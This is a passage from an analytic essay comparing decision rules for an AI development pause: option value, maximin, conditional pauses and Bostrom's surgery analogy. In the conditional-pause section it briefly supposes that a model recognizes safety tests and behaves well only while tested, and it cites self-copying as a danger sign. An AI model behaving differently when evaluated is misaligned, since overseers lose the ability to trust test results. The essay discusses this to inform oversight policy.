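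Waiting for a perfect test is worth 3 units more than releasing the device, even though the device is probably safe. All of that gain comes from the test. A test that makes both kinds of mistake, like the last one in the table, can leave the company worse off than not waiting.

So "we might learn something" is a weak argument for a pause unless somebody can say what people would learn and what they would do differently. The rule can include both effects. In this example, *e* is the share of dangerous devices that the test catches, and *C* includes the safe devices it rejects. If *e* and *C* already include these effects, adding option value as a further reason to pause would count them twice.

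Option value can also favor going ahead, because the company may learn more from a small release it can reverse than from another year in the laboratory.

### Preparing to regulate without pausing

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, wants governments to keep their options open without slowing companies down. Its director and one of its senior fellows, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution within ten years, nobody knows how, some government oversight will be unavoidable, and building the capacity for it takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and prepare to write good ones later. They recommend:

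- making companies report on their models and protecting employees who warn about dangers
- paying for more government testing of models
- helping companies stop spies from stealing their models
- hiring many more AI experts than governments currently need
- writing rules that take effect only if a stated event occurs, and that agencies can update.

The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money on this. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would easily justify it. In terms of the rule, they are looking for policies with a very small *C*, which are worth adopting even if *p* and *e* are small too.

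This is partly persuasive. They predicted in April that a better informed government would be less heavy-handed in an emergency. Less than two months later, the American government shut down Fable without a published standard or a settled way to restore it, which is roughly what they hoped preparation would prevent.

The weakness is that options expire. For example, a government can't stop a model from spreading once somebody has published it, however many experts the government has hired. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, but they don't say what evidence would show that it had. One reader of Bullock's shorter version (2026) identified the same gap, writing that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Another doubted that American agencies could build independent expertise, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the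 president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

Winter and Bullock also reject a treaty against frontier AI and a moratorium on building data centers, calling both bad policies with no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But someone who wants a pause could still support nearly all the preparations on their list, because inspectors, secure reporting and good tests would make a pause easier to enforce and to end.

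### Avoiding the worst case

All of these calculations need a value for *p*. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that the standard methods work poorly when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster. Experts in decision-making have not agreed on what to do instead.

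One candidate is the maximin rule, which is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner used this idea to defend a version of the precautionary principle, and took the conditions for applying it from John Rawls. Rawls thought maximin made sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and could hardly accept the worst outcome.

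The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who followed maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane taking them there might crash. Defenders can reply that people know plane crashes are rare, and that maximin is for cases where nobody knows the odds.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

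1. The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
2. It is very unlikely, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost on average.
3. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
4. Extremely bad outcomes are more likely than they would be under a normal bell curve.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify acting, so maximin adds little. The third and fourth are harder when precautions cost a great deal or give up very large gains, as a long AI pause might. *Maximin* also warns about "miracles", the opposite of worst cases, which offer a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit.

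Rawls's second condition fits a short pause better than a permanent ban. People who expect AI to cure diseases care a lot about those cures, but a six-month pause delays them by about six months, while a ban may prevent them.

Another problem with maximin is that its verdict depends entirely on whether a disaster is possible after a pause. With the numbers used earlier, the worst case is a loss of 100 without a pause and 103 with one, because the pause removes only half the risk and adds its own loss of 3 even if the disaster still happens. Maximin therefore favors going ahead. If the pause removed all the risk, its worst case would be a loss of 3, and maximin would favor pausing even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. For AI, a disaster after a pause is surely possible.

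Opponents of a pause can also describe a worst case that could follow from pausing, such as a pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped. If both choices could end in extinction, maximin doesn't favor either one, and people have to go back to asking which is more likely to.

### Agreeing on a trigger

Under a conditional pause, people agree in advance to pause only if certain evidence appears. This can help when they disagree about reference classes, because the same evidence may lead them to the same decision.

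Suppose dangerous devices fail a test 80% of the time and safe devices fail it 10% of the time. The table shows how people with different starting estimates should revise them. They all still use the 6% threshold.

| Chance of disaster before the test | After the device fails | After the device passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 4.8% | 29% | 1.1% |
| 7.7% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
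| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Before the test, the forecasters at 4.8% and 7.7% disagreed about whether to pause. Afterward they agree whatever the result, and so do the people who started at 1% and 10%. Only the person who started at 50% would still pause after one passed test. Passing a second, independent test would lower that person's estimate to 4.7%, so they would go ahead too.

Independence matters here because a model that recognizes one safety test and behaves well may do the same in the next, so ten passes might be little better as evidence than one. If dangerous models fail a test no more often than safe ones, the results give nobody a reason to change the reference class they started with.

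A conditional pause also requires less of companies than stopping now, since they give up nothing until the trigger occurs. Researchers can study more capable models in the meantime. But the pause could come too late, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that models can do harm before anyone releases them. The trigger therefore has to be an early sign of danger, such as a model completing most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, and tests have to take place during training.

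A poorly chosen trigger can also go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California safety bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update such definitions. This would help, but it would also let companies lobby for a higher threshold just as their models approached the old one.

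### Superintelligence as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation in his analogy: the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

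His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. When the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%.

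Bostrom then allows for waiting. In this version, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. His formula gives these results for a starting risk of 20%:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 20% a year, the best wait is 7.3 years.

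More elaborate versions assume that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. In one version, the starting risk is unknown and a series of tests gives clues about it. The best policy there is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, much like a conditional pause.

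Bostrom says none of this is a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and one that exempts national security may push AI work into the military. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses its head start to work on safety, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

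### Whose operation is it?

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that it ignores future generations and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. He also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but nobody has asked the people whom superintelligence might kill. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

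Readers made similar objections in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only living people as his overall view, but thinks it deserves consideration alongside others. He added that analyzing the trade-offs can be useful whoever makes the final decision. Another commenter defended the focus on living people, pointing to falling birth rates and surveys in which most people do not consider extinction uniquely bad.

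That may be true of how most people think, but they could reject Bostrom's result without caring about the distant future. He notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model would then approve of killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 4% could live 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would agree to that, even among people who care only about those alive today.

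The comparison with surgery is also weakest for estimating risk. A heart surgeon can tell a patient that about 2% of people die during or soon after a routine bypass, because surgeons have done the operation millions of times. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so Bostrom has to assume a level of risk in his model, and the comparison doesn't help him choose it.

It is much better at showing that waiting has a downside. Bostrom is right about this, and people who compare AI to Russian roulette tend to leave it out.

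### Do these rules avoid choosing a reference class?

Decision rules mostly move the choice of reference class into the estimates they require. The expected value rule needs *p*, and anyone estimating it from past cases has to choose which cases to use. The other three numbers need comparisons too. An estimate of *e* might come from past moratoria, and would be higher if based on gene splicing than on nuclear tests. An estimate of *C* might come from delayed medicines or from abandoned reactors. Part of *L* is a moral judgment about whether future people count, which past cases cannot supply.

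These numbers can matter more than the dispute about *p*:

| Change to the original example | New threshold for *p* | Verdict at 1%, 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | Go ahead, pause, pause |
| The pause removes a quarter of the risk instead of half | 12% | Go ahead, go ahead, pause |
| The loss is ten times as large | 0.6% | Pause in all three |
| The pause costs ten times as much | 60% | Go ahead in all three |

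Two people whose estimates of the loss differ tenfold could argue about whether AI is more like a medicine or an app without changing either one's decision.

Bostrom's model works the same way. With a 20% risk, waiting another year is worthwhile in the model if that removes more than about a tenth of the risk. If counting future people made the loss 100 times as large and left the harm from waiting unchanged, removing a thousandth of the risk would be enough.

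Rules that avoid numbers still rely on comparisons. Someone using maximin has to decide which disasters are realistic enough to count, usually by asking whether anything similar has happened. Winter and Bullock avoid forecasting what AI will do, but they need an interim default, which they base on the view that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That view draws on the same broad reference class that Elmore's critic used, and they admit that it is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary one they reject.

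A conditional pause comes closest to avoiding the problem, since good evidence can bring people with different starting estimates to the same decision. But testers have to know how often dangerous systems fail the test that the pause depends on, and they can only learn that from systems already known to be dangerous. No such superintelligent systems exist, so testers have to use today's models and assume that later ones will fail in similar ways.
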